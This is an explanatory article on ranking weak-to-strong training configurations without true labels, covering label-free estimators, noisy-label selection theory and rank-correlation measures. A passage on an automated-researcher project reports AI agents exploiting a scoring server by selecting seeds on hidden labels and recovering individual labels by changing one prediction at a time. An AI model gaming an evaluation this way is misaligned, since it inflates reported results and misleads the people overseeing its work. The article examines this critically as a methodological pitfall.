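# Ranking weak-to-strong training configurations without ground-truth labels

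## What is being ranked, and why are there no labels to rank with?

Weak-to-strong training means training a capable machine-learning model on answers from a less capable one. Some of these answers, or labels, are wrong, and developers hope the capable model will learn the task without learning all of the mistakes. They must choose the training method, the model that supplies the labels, and how long to train, among other things. Normally they would try several options and check each result against correct answers, but here they don't have correct answers. Researchers have proposed scores that don't require correct answers and should still rise and fall with a model's accuracy. These scores are often far off as estimates of accuracy, but they could still be useful if they put a set of trained models in the right order.

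### The weak-to-strong setup

Developers steer language models largely by having people rate the models' answers. Once a model produces work that people cannot judge, such as a million lines of intricate code, the ratings will contain errors that nobody can find. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI expected this problem to arise later and could not study it directly. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they therefore introduced a setup in which a small model stands in for the human and a large model stands in for the superhuman one.

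For their language tasks, they split each dataset in half. They finetuned (trained further) a small pretrained model on the true labels of the first half to make the weak supervisor. The supervisor's predictions on the second half are the weak labels. They then finetuned a large model, the student, on the weak labels. For comparison, they also finetuned a copy of the large model on true labels. This copy, the ceiling model, shows roughly how well the large model can do the task with correct supervision.

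The students almost always beat their supervisors. To express by how much, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student accuracy} - \text{weak accuracy}}{\text{ceiling accuracy} - \text{weak accuracy}}$$

A student that copies its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling model scores 1. In one of their experiments, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labeled photographs for a student built on a much stronger vision model, DINO ViT-B/8. AlexNet classified 56.6% of the test images correctly, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%. The student gained 7.6 points out of a possible 18.3, a PGR of 41.5%.

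The same experiment had a second student, built on a smaller DINO model. It reached only 60.7% accuracy, but its ceiling was also low, at 63.7%, so its PGR was about 58%. The second student therefore ranks above the first by PGR, even though its accuracy is lower. When all the students share one supervisor and one ceiling, PGR rises linearly with student accuracy, so the two measures give the same ranking. They can disagree when the supervisor or the strong model varies. PGR is a sensible way to judge how well a method draws out what a model can already do, but accuracy is the better measure for choosing a model to use.

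### The choices to be ranked

The simplest method, naive finetuning, trains the student only to reproduce the weak labels. Burns and colleagues also tried an auxiliary confidence loss, which mixes each weak label with the student's current guess so that the student can keep its own answer when the supervisor is wrong. On the language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than naive finetuning. They also tried bootstrapping, in which each model in a series labels data for the next, larger one. This improved results on chess puzzles and, only a little, on the language tasks, but did not improve them on reward modeling (predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer).

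The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models, using a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter student. The confidence loss beat the plain loss on 16 of 21 datasets, but this result was too weak to establish an average benefit. The ranking of methods changes with the task and the model sizes, so a developer has to work it out again for each new case.

Each method also has its own settings. The confidence loss has a weight, α, that sets how much of the training target comes from the student's own guess. Burns and colleagues raised α over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for the rest. Every method needs a learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's parameters, and a number of epochs, or passes through the training data. Burns and colleagues used two epochs for the language tasks, five for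 chess and one for reward modeling, while EleutherAI used three throughout.

The choice of supervisor can also vary. Several models, human experts or sets of rules can supply labels, and the most accurate may not be the best teacher. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, treat this choice as a decision problem in its own right. They prove, for students that learn linearly, that a supervisor's value depends on its errors after the student's learning has filtered them. A supervisor can make many errors and still teach well if few of them are inherited, meaning that the student repeats them.

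The last two choices, the random seed and the checkpoint, matter more than they seem to. A random seed fixes the random parts of a training run, such as the order of the examples. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in training. In the reward-modeling runs of Burns and colleagues, students far stronger than their supervisors often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the data, so the last checkpoint was not the best.

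A configuration is one complete set of these choices (method, supervisor, settings, seed, checkpoint). Four methods, three supervisors, three learning rates, five seeds and ten checkpoints already make 1,800 configurations.

### Why true labels are not available to choose with

In most of machine learning, picking one of 1,800 candidates would be routine, though expensive. The developer sets aside some labeled examples as a validation set, scores every candidate on them and keeps the best. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) describes this as the usual way to choose algorithms, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and checkpoints.

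Researchers who study weak-to-strong training can do this too, because they know the answers to their tasks and have only hidden them. Burns and colleagues reported that they checked students against true labels many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard, they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks. They also noted that no true labels will exist for tasks beyond human judgment. To see how much better a perfect choice would do, they picked the checkpoint with the best true accuracy, but they wrote that this "cheats" and did not count it as a valid method.

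The way EleutherAI divided its data shows where the boundary lies. One portion carries true labels and trains the supervisor. Two more carry only the supervisor's predictions: the student learns from one of them, and the other determines when its training stops. True labels return in the fourth portion, the test set, for the final measurement. Anyone who uses that fourth portion to choose among students has assumed the problem away. If there are enough true labels to pick the best of many models, there are true labels to train on as well, and the weak supervisor is no longer the only source of information. (A small number of true labels might be enough for choosing and too few for training. That is a milder problem, and a real one, but it is not the problem that weak-to-strong training was set up to study.)

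A recent project shows how much hidden labels can contribute to a result. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents try to raise PGR on a dataset of chat preferences. The agents had no true labels in their working environment, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that returned a PGR computed from the true labels. Two of the human researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 after spending seven days tuning four earlier methods. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. Some of their work was pure selection on the hidden labels. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many random seeds, kept the model that scored best and used it to train the next generation. Agents also recovered individual labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that with unlimited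 submissions their test set was essentially a validation set.

The 0.97 is good evidence that a search with true feedback can find an excellent configuration, but it gives no reason to think that someone with the same candidates and no server would have known which one to keep.

One could try to get around this by choosing a configuration on a task with known answers and then using it on the task without them. Wen and colleagues tested something close to this by applying two of the agents' ideas to mathematics and coding data, where the hyperparameters could be retuned. The best idea worked on both, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on code. They also tried one of the top ideas on a production-scale model, where it gained half a point, which was within the noise. A choice made elsewhere is thus better than nothing, but it can fail, and nobody would notice the failure without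 labels on the new task.

Researchers in related fields have also tuned methods with labels that their problem assumes they don't have. In positive-unlabeled learning, a developer has confirmed examples of one class, and the rest of the data is unlabeled. Earlier work usually tuned its algorithms on validation sets that contained both kinds of label, and *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) argues that this is inconsistent with the definition of the problem. Research on weakly supervised learning, which trains models on cheap and unreliable labels, often relied on clean validation labels too. *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) replaced these with weak labels and found that the selected models did no better than models with randomly chosen hyperparameters and barely beat the weak labels themselves. This shows that a method's reputation can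 depend on clean labels that its users were not supposed to have. It doesn't measure the effect in weak-to-strong training, because the experiments ranked training settings for noisy-label methods, with no weaker model as the supervisor.

### Scores that need no true labels

Without true labels, a developer can still observe how a student behaves on unlabeled examples. A label-free estimator turns such observations into a number that is meant to track accuracy. The simplest ones rest on agreement. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) gives the two definitions side by side, for models $h$ and $h'$, an input $x$ and its true label $y$:

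$$\text{Acc}(h) = \Pr[h(x) = y], \qquad \text{Agr}(h, h') = \Pr[h(x) = h'(x)]$$

The true label appears in the first and not in the second, so anyone with unlabeled inputs and two models can compute agreement.

If $h'$ is the weak supervisor, the result is weak-label agreement, the share of held-out examples on which the student gives the supervisor's answer. If $h'$ is another trained model, the result is agreement among models. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes a finding that made agreement among models attractive. Two copies of a network that differ only in their random starting point or data order agree with each other about as often as each is right, provided the test data resemble the training data.

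Confidence scores use the probabilities that a model assigns to its answers. The most common one averages the probability of the model's top answer over all test examples. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) pairs confidence with dispersity, which measures how evenly the predictions spread over the possible classes, because a model can be highly confident while giving nearly every example the same label.

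Consistency scores measure whether a model's answers are compatible when the question changes in a way that should not matter. One of the agents in Wen and colleagues' project used such a score during training. If a model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better than reply B, it should give B a 30% chance when their order is swapped.

The remaining family compares the student with its supervisor in more detail than a count of matching answers. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) uses the misfit, the average squared difference between the two models' numerical predictions. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) compares the models' internal representations of their inputs, and measures how far the strong model's main directions of variation cover what the weak model's leave out.

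All of these scores depend on the assumption that score and accuracy rise and fall together. *AgentSSL* (2026), a paper on AI agents that write training programs for mostly unlabeled data, warns that the assumptions behind such criteria may not hold across datasets or models.

### Estimating accuracy and ordering students

Label-free evaluation can mean estimating each model's accuracy or ranking the models, and an estimator can do one well and the other badly. Suppose three students have true accuracies of 70%, 72% and 75%. An estimator that gives them 85%, 88% and 93% is off by at least fifteen points every time but still ranks the best student first. If a second estimator gives 71%, 74% and 73%, it is never off by more than two points, yet it ranks the 72% student first.

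Which of the two estimators is more useful depends on the decision. A developer judging whether a model is good enough to use needs its accuracy, and relying on the first estimator would be dangerous. A developer choosing among configurations needs only their order, often only the top of it, so the first estimator is more useful. Even a perfect ranking doesn't show whether the top configuration is good enough to use.

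The literature does not always separate the tasks, and it also varies in what it ranks. Deng and colleagues distinguish between estimating one fixed model's accuracy on many unlabeled test sets and ranking many models on one unlabeled test set. Choosing a configuration is the second kind of problem. A score that does well on the first may work by detecting which test sets are hard, which does not help when every candidate is evaluated on the same one. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) explicitly aims to rank, but it ranks domains of text, so its results apply to students only by analogy.

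Burns and colleagues listed this question among their open problems: "Can we reliably estimate generalization error at test time without any labels?" Three years later, *AgentSSL* still listed model selection without a large labeled validation set as an open challenge. Ranking students is less demanding than estimating their generalization error, and researchers can test a ranking method on tasks with known answers, provided they withhold the true labels until the method has produced its ranking.

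## How can an estimate be wrong about accuracy and right about order?

Ranking depends on the differences between estimates, and an error that two estimates have in common drops out of their difference. Write $A_i$ for the true accuracy of configuration $i$ and $\hat{A}_i$ for a label-free estimate of it. The estimate splits into four parts:

$$\hat{A}_i = A_i + B + b_i + s_i$$

Here $B$ is a bias that all the configurations share, $b_i$ is a bias specific to configuration $i$, and $s_i$ is sampling noise, which arises because the test examples are finite in number. For two configurations the difference is

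$$\hat{A}_i - \hat{A}_j = (A_i - A_j) + (b_i - b_j) + (s_i - s_j)$$

Comparing two configurations cancels the bias their estimates share. With enough test examples, the noise also becomes negligible, and the estimator then ranks the two in the wrong order only if the biases specific to each differ by more than the true accuracy gap and in the opposite direction.

In the earlier example with three students, the estimator with large errors has biases of +15, +16 and +18 points, from the worst student to the best. Most of this bias is common to all three, and the rest favors the better students, so the estimated order is correct. The estimator with small errors has biases of +1, +2 and −2 points. Its biases for the 72% and 75% students differ by four points, more than the true gap of three, so it ranks those two in the wrong order.

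The scale doesn't matter either. If the estimate is the same strictly increasing function of accuracy for every configuration, the order is right even if the numbers look nothing like accuracies. Some biases can even help with ranking. *The Amenability Framework* (2025), a paper on choosing whom to target (with advertisements, for example), describes a bias that grows with the true value. It pushes the estimates apart, so sampling noise is less likely to swap their order.

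Extra data reduces noise but not specific bias. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, built pools of 30 answers of known quality and gave some of them elaborate wording that added no content. Language models then judged the answers in pairs, and several preferred the elaborate ones. Such a judge ranks a worse, elaborate answer above a better, terse one whenever the quality gap is smaller than the bonus it gives for elaboration. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, ranking answers by their number of wins recovered only half of the true top five, and more comparisons did not help. The study ranked answers rather than trained models, but a student could also have a trait that raises its score without raising its accuracy.

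It therefore matters whether a bias is really shared. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a strict teacher who marks everybody down and still gets the ranking right. The study compared automatic graders with human ones on nine language models' answers to 400 trivia questions. One crude grader checked only whether a reference answer appeared in the response. Its agreement with people, corrected for chance, was 64, compared with 96 for the human graders. Yet its ranking of the nine models had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking, where 1 means an identical order. The small model Mistral 7B, used as a grader, scored 66 for agreement and 0.98 for ranking. This is good evidence that crude scores can rank well, but the task was easier because the graders had the reference answers and the nine models ranged widely in ability, from Llama-2 7B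 to GPT-4 Turbo.

### Weak labels that are wrong at random

For weak-label agreement there is a simple case in which the order is certain to survive. Suppose that the task has two classes, that the weak supervisor mislabels a share $e$ of the examples, and that its errors are independent of the student's. The student can match the weak label by being right when the supervisor is right, or by being wrong when the supervisor is wrong (with two classes there is only one wrong answer to give). So, for a student with accuracy $A$,

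$$\text{agreement} = (1-e)A + e(1-A) = e + (1-2e)A$$

At $e = 0.3$, a student with 90% accuracy agrees with the weak labels 66% of the time, and a student with 80% accuracy agrees 62% of the time. These agreement rates underestimate accuracy by 24 and 18 points, but they rank the students correctly. The underestimate is six points larger for the better student, which narrows the true gap from ten points to four. The order stays correct for any $e$ below one half. At one half every student scores 50%, and above it the ranking reverses.

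Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, show that labels with accuracy $q$ shrink the expected gap between two such classifiers to $2q-1$ times its true size, which is 40% of it at $q = 0.7$. Noise can hide a smaller gap more easily. One of their bounds on the chance of picking the worse classifier depends on the number of examples times the square of the expected gap. By that bound, weak labels with 70% accuracy need 6.25 times as many examples as true labels do. This is often practical when the supervisor is a model and the examples are unlabeled. When the weak labels come from people and each one costs money, a large enough budget is better spent on one label each for many examples than on majority votes for fewer, as Dorner and Hardt prove.

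Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, give the formula for $c$ classes:

$$\text{noisy error} = e + \left(1 - \frac{c\,e}{c-1}\right) \times \text{true error}$$

The order is correct if every example has the same chance of a wrong label and all the wrong labels are equally likely. With ten classes, it then stays correct until 90% of the labels are wrong. Toner and Storkey trained a network on images of handwritten digits after corrupting 36% of the labels in this way, and its checkpoints fell almost exactly on the predicted line. They also prove that with any other kind of label noise, selection isn't guaranteed to find the best model in every set of candidates on every dataset, though the order of a particular set may still be correct.

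Even in this favorable case, all the students need the same $e$, a condition that is easy to violate when the configurations use different supervisors. Suppose one student has 80% accuracy and its supervisor errs on 10% of examples, while another has 90% accuracy and its supervisor errs on 30%. If each student is scored against its own supervisor, the formula gives 74% for the worse student and 66% for the better one. Scoring both against the more accurate supervisor gives 74% and 82%, which puts them in the right order. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the same problem with judges, where a model with a lenient judge can outrank a better one with a strict judge. It corrects for this with a statistical model that has a separate term for each judge's severity.

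### What a noisy validation set guarantees

Real supervisors don't spread their errors evenly. They may miss most rare cases and almost never raise a false alarm, for instance. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved a result that allows for some of this. Their theorem has three assumptions:

- The noise depends only on the true class. Within a class, hard examples are no more likely to have a wrong label than easy ones.
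- For each class, the correct label is likelier than any single wrong one.
- The set of possible classifiers includes a perfect one, with 100% true accuracy.

Under these assumptions, the perfect classifier has the highest expected accuracy on the noisy labels, $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the overall noise rate. Any classifier whose expected accuracy on these labels approaches this maximum also approaches perfect true accuracy.

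Chen and colleagues conclude that a noisy validation set is reliable for model selection, but their theorem establishes only which classifier scores highest. It doesn't guarantee that the more accurate of two imperfect classifiers scores higher, or that the best candidate scores highest when none is perfect. Students in weak-to-strong training are normally imperfect. Toner and Storkey relax the third assumption from a perfect classifier to the best that any classifier could achieve on the task, but they consider it unlikely that ordinary training reaches even that.

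Sampling noise comes on top. Chen and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 noisy validation examples, a classifier's measured score exceeds its expected score by at most 4.8 points, with 99% probability. They consider this tight. For ranking it may not be, since 30% random noise shrinks a ten-point gap to four. (The bound is cautious, and if two students are scored on the same examples, some of the noise cancels.)

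### When the two classes have different error rates

A case with two classes shows the distance between finding a perfect classifier and ordering imperfect ones. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the shares of the two classes, $e_0$ and $e_1$ the supervisor's error rates on them, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ the student's. The student's accuracy is

$$A = 1 - (p_0 m_0 + p_1 m_1)$$

One step in the proof by Chen and colleagues gives the amount by which agreement falls short of its maximum. With two classes it becomes

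$$\text{agreement} = (1-\varepsilon) - \big[\,p_0(1-2e_0)\,m_0 + p_1(1-2e_1)\,m_1\,\big]$$

The two expressions contain the same mistakes with different weights. If the supervisor errs on 10% of class 0 and 40% of class 1, the weights $1-2e_0$ and $1-2e_1$ are 0.8 and 0.2. A mistake on class 0 then costs a student four times as much agreement as a mistake on class 1, although both cost the same accuracy. Here are two students on a task where the classes are equally common:

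| | Errors on class 0 | Errors on class 1 | True accuracy | Weak-label agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student P | 5% | 25% | 85% | 70.5% |
| Student Q | 16% | 4% | 90% | 68.2% |
| Perfect student | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% |

All the assumptions of the theorem hold, and the perfect student ranks first. But P ranks above Q, although Q is five points more accurate. P makes most of its mistakes in the class where the weak labels are poor, so they lower its score only a little. This can't happen if one student is at least as good as the other on both classes. It can happen when one student makes fewer errors on one class but more on the other, as might result from changing the decision threshold or the class weights in training.

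Balanced error, the average of the error rates on the two classes, can still rank students correctly when the noise rates are unequal. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) reports a proof by Menon and colleagues that the classifier with the lowest balanced error on clean labels also has the lowest on corrupted ones. To apply this here, one computes agreement separately on the examples the supervisor put in class 0 and those it put in class 1, then averages the two. Student P then gets 69.2% and student Q 72.0%, which is the right order. This works because the noise still depends only on the true class, and because the classes are equally common, so balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy.

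Noise that also depends on the example is harder to correct. Dorner and Hardt give the exact condition for two classes. Only the examples on which two students disagree can affect their order. Let $d_b$ be the share of examples that only the better student gets right and $d_w$ the share that only the worse one gets right, with $q_b$ and $q_w$ the accuracy of the labels on each set. The expected difference in agreement is

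$$(2q_b - 1)\,d_b - (2q_w - 1)\,d_w$$

Suppose one student is 90% accurate and another is 80% accurate, with only the better student right on $d_b = 14\%$ of examples and only the worse student right on $d_w = 4\%$. If the weak labels are right on 60% of the first set and 95% of the second, the better student's estimated lead is 2.8 − 3.6 = −0.8 points, so the worse student ranks higher. Inherited errors push the estimate in this direction when the worse student has more of them, because mistakes copied from the weak labels are scored as correct.

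In experiments, selecting with noisy labels has often worked better than these theorems guarantee. Toner and Storkey trained neural networks on ten noisy datasets with six loss functions and used noisy validation accuracy to decide when to stop. In 93% of the settings, the result was better than with a clean validation set or within the uncertainty. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern on a million clothing photographs with real labeling errors, where the checkpoint chosen with noisy labels reached 69.1% accuracy and the one chosen with clean labels reached 69.0%.

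A likely reason is that, within one run, one type of mistake seldom becomes rarer while another becomes more common. Toner and Storkey prove, for a simplified kind of noise, that if every type of mistake becomes rarer up to the same epoch and more common afterwards, then noisy and clean accuracy peak together. In practice, they found that the different types usually reach their minimum within a couple of epochs of one another. Noisy accuracy was less reliable for choosing the depth of a decision tree. With 42% of labels switched between particular pairs of classes, the depth it selected was 18% less accurate than the best one, while a neural network trained on the same data stopped at nearly the right time.

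In one of the datasets, the wrong labels came from a linear classifier with 28% accuracy, which is closer to a weak supervisor. On that dataset, noisy stopping stayed within three points of clean stopping for five of the six loss functions. For the sixth, noisy stopping averaged 54% and clean stopping 75%, with large differences between runs. These results are evidence about choosing a checkpoint within a run, and much weaker evidence about comparing methods or supervisors.

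### Small errors and a random order

An estimator can also be nearly right about every accuracy and still be of little use for ranking students with similar accuracies. Suppose its errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one percentage point, which would be excellent for estimating accuracy. If two students are 0.2 points apart, the estimator will order them correctly only about 56% of the time. An estimator that is 20 points too low for every student, with student-specific errors that have a standard deviation of 0.05 points, would almost always order them correctly. Average error, the usual measure of an estimator's quality, combines shared and specific bias, so it doesn't show how much of each an estimator has.

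*Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* found a similar problem when ranking domains of text rather than models. On Amazon reviews, accuracies clustered near 70% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and most of the correlations between estimated and true rankings were close to zero. Rankings were more reliable on a dataset where accuracy varied more between domains, but the predictions of the model's errors were also better there, so the spread may not be the whole explanation. *The Progress Illusion* found the same weakness when language models evaluate other models. Their evaluations correlate poorly with human judgments when the models being compared perform similarly.

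Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that with enough data an estimator orders configurations correctly if each one's bias is smaller than half the smallest gap between true accuracies. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a large bias shared by all configurations would violate it without changing the order. They also consider a judge whose verdicts of right or wrong are correct at the same rate $r$ for every model. Without further assumptions, the judge is guaranteed to order two models correctly only if their accuracies differ by more than $2(1-r)$. When a supervisor judges students on a two-class task, $r$ is the supervisor's own accuracy. A supervisor that is right 70% of the time therefore guarantees the order only for students more than 60 percentage points apart. If its errors were independent of the students' errors,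 it would order them correctly however small the gap, given enough examples.

Real judges fall between these extremes. Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3 70B to label the MMLU knowledge test, on which it scores 79%, and ranked ten leading models against those labels. The resulting ranking differed strongly from the true one. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024) measured the selection regret from choosing the best model with a noisy substitute for the true labels. Across 18 collections of models, the regret ranged from about 1% to 16%.

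## How is a ranking checked against held-back labels?

Researchers can test a label-free estimator on tasks whose labels they already have. They hide the labels, use the estimator to rank the configurations, and compare that ranking with the ranking by true accuracy. The result depends heavily on which configurations are included, how the two rankings are compared, and whether the hidden labels influenced the estimator.

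### The steps of an audit

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022), in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, tested label-free scores on a million checkpoints. The models were image classifiers that trained on labeled pictures of one kind, such as photographs, and unlabeled pictures of another kind, such as clip art, and then had to classify the second kind. For each of 31 tasks, they trained models with ten algorithms, using 100 random hyperparameter settings per algorithm, and saved each model 20 times during training. They computed the label-free scores and the true accuracy for every checkpoint.

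The same procedure works for weak-to-strong training:

1. Choose tasks with known answers and fix the grid of configurations. The grid should contain the options that a developer would really be choosing among, because hopeless ones are easy to rank last and make any estimator look better.
2. Train every configuration on the weak labels only.
3. Compute each estimator for each configuration without true labels. Write down the scores, whether a high or a low score counts as good, and how to break ties.
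4. Reveal the held-back labels and measure the true accuracy of every configuration.
5. Compare the two orders, separately for each task.

Measuring every configuration in step 4 takes a lot of compute, so some researchers measure only the ones that an estimator picks. Zaveri (2026) did both in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*. Zaveri tuned image classifiers for a kind of picture that was absent from training, using validation scores from the kinds that were present. Zaveri measured all 64 configurations on eight tasks, and only the picks of two competing selection rules on another 14. Measuring only the picks showed which rule picked better, but not how well either rule ranked the full set of configurations.

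The existing audit closest to weak-to-strong training is probably in *Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* (2023). The paper ranks small neural networks in a weak-supervision setting by upper and lower bounds on their accuracy, which can be computed without true labels, then correlates this ranking with the ranking by test accuracy. The comparison by accuracy covers only eight models, so a few swaps in the ranking change the correlation a lot.

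### Measures of rank fidelity

Suppose an audit has five configurations, A to E, and two estimators, X and Y.

| Configuration | True accuracy | Estimate by X | Estimate by Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 71 | 63 | 61 |
| C | 72 | 62 | 62 |
| D | 74 | 61 | 70 |
| E | 78 | 70 | 63 |

Estimators X and Y produce the same five numbers but assign them to different configurations. Every estimate is too low, so both estimators have the same mean absolute error, 9.8 points. X puts the best configuration first but reverses the order of B, C and D. Y's only mistake is putting D above E.

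Spearman's rho compares the positions in the two orders. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of configuration $i$, and there are $n$ configurations without ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Rho is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders, and 0 on average for random orders. For X, B and D are each two places off, so the squared differences add up to 8 and rho is 0.6. For Y, they add up to 2 and rho is 0.9. Because rho squares the differences, one large displacement lowers it more than several small ones with the same total.

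Kendall's tau looks at pairs. If $C$ pairs are in the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs are in opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

X gets seven of the ten pairs right, so its tau is 0.4. Y gets nine right, for a tau of 0.8. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order, 70% for X and 90% for Y. Without ties it equals $(\tau+1)/2$, so it contains the same information as tau and is easier to read.

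Rho and tau ignore the size of the gaps, which protects them from outliers in a way that the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is not. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives an example in which adding one extreme point to noisy scores produces a Pearson correlation of 0.99, while Kendall's tau is 0.82. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) reports an earlier finding of the same problem in comparisons of translation systems. In weak-to-strong training, a student that collapsed to a constant answer could be such an outlier.

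Ties need a decision. The common version for ties, tau-b, is

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_a)(C+D+T_e)}}$$

where $T_a$ counts the pairs tied only in true accuracy and $T_e$ those tied only in the estimate. If X had given B and C the same score of 62, then $C$ would be 7, $D$ would be 2 and tau-b would be 0.53. Deutsch and colleagues prefer a pairwise accuracy that counts a pair as right if it's in the right order or tied in both rankings. Here that is still 70%, and the simple conversion from tau no longer holds.

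The choice between tau-b and pairwise accuracy matters when an estimator gives every configuration in a group the same score. Tau-b is then undefined, so an audit that averages over many groups usually drops that group, while pairwise accuracy keeps it. When Deutsch and colleagues sorted one translation metric's scores into a few coarse buckets, its average correlation rose substantially because many difficult groups had dropped out of the average.

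Pairwise accuracy is the natural measure for choosing between two configurations, such as a new method and the current one. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, report that the WMT conference's yearly comparison of translation metrics adopted it for this reason. They also found a drawback, which is that pairwise accuracy can take only $n(n-1)/2 + 1$ values for $n$ systems. On one set of 14 systems, 21 metrics shared only 11 distinct values.

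Soft pairwise accuracy compares how confidently the human ratings and the metric separate each pair of systems. A permutation test randomly swaps the two systems' outputs, example by example, and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the real one. This gives one p-value from the human ratings and one from the metric, and the pair's score is 1 minus the absolute difference between them. The WMT comparison used this measure in 2024, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that it did so again in 2025. For student models, the measure would stop a difference in true accuracy that could easily be chance from counting as much as a clear one. It needs a score for every example, which agreement and confidence provide, but a comparison of internal representations may give only one number per model.

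### Getting the top right

None of these measures gives special weight to the best configuration, which is often the only one a developer will use. Musgrave and colleagues imagine a score that orders all checkpoints perfectly, except that a model with 0% accuracy scores highest. Its rho would be close to 1, but a developer who chose the top-scoring checkpoint would get that model.

Weighted tau makes mistakes near the top more expensive. Each pair gets a weight $w_{ij}$, and

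$$\tau_w = \frac{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, s_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is +1 if the two rankings agree on the pair and −1 if they disagree. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, uses the sum $1/r_i + 1/r_j$ as the weight, with $r = 1$ for the best configuration. He computes the result once with the ranks from each order and averages the two. This is also the default in the software library SciPy. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, mainly want to find the best model, so they use true ranks and the much steeper product $1/r_i^2 \times 1/r_j^2$.

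Selection regret depends only on which configuration is ranked first. It is the accuracy of the best configuration minus the accuracy of the one with the highest estimate. X ranks E first and has a regret of zero, while Y ranks D first and has a regret of 4 points.

| Measure | X | Y | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 9.8 points | 9.8 points | Is this configuration good enough? |
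| Spearman's rho | 0.6 | 0.9 | Which part of a large grid can be dropped? |
| Kendall's tau | 0.4 | 0.8 | Which of two configurations is better? |
| Pairwise accuracy | 70% | 90% | Which of two configurations is better? |
| Weighted tau, SciPy default | 0.53 | 0.67 | Which ones belong on a shortlist? |
| Weighted tau, Zouhar and colleagues | 0.81 | 0.06 | Which are the best one or two? |
| Selection regret | 0 points | 4 points | Which single configuration should be used? |

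Y scores better on every ordinary rank measure but worse when only the top pick matters. Which estimator scores better also depends on which of the two weighted versions of tau is used, so "weighted tau" means little unless the audit states the weights. Lombardo (2025) points out in *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients* that when the weights depend on both orders, some weighted coefficients need not average zero over random orders. An easy way to check is to shuffle the estimates many times and average the resulting coefficients.

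Regret should also be compared with a baseline. A random pick from the five configurations would have an average regret of 5 points, so Y's pick is barely better than chance despite its rho of 0.9. X's perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a random pick would match it one time in five. Regret becomes informative when averaged over many tasks.

Real audits show the same conflict. Zaveri compared two validation scores on the eight fully measured tasks. The score with the higher average rho (0.82 against 0.75) also had the higher average regret (2.1 points against 1.2). Mkrtchian (2026) found a far larger gap in *Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration for First-Shot Anomalous Sound Detection*, which ranked 51 configurations of a system that listens for faulty machines, using a score that needs no recordings of faults. With one audio model, rho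 was 0.80, but the top-ranked configuration scored 45.3 on the official measure, while the best scored 59.8 and a random one averaged 57.5. The label-free score rewarded treating recordings evenly, and the top-ranked configuration treated them so evenly that it detected almost nothing.

It therefore makes sense to report several measures together. *How Many Validation Labels Do You Need?* (2023) pairs rho with regret, which it calls the optimal gap. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, report average errors next to both rho and tau for language models. (Their method predicts a full benchmark score from a few graded questions, so it isn't label-free.)

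### Pooling easy comparisons with hard ones

An estimator can have a high correlation in an audit and still be useless for choosing between configurations. Suppose the audit pools three datasets with three configurations each. The true accuracies are 60, 61 and 62% on the hardest dataset, 75, 76 and 77% on the middle one, and 90, 91 and 92% on the easiest. The estimator gives higher scores on easier datasets but reverses the order of the configurations within each dataset, so the worst one always ranks first. Its rho over all nine is 0.8 and its pairwise accuracy is 75%, because 27 of the 36 pairs compare different datasets. Those 27 comparisons don't help a developer who has one task and wants the best student for it.

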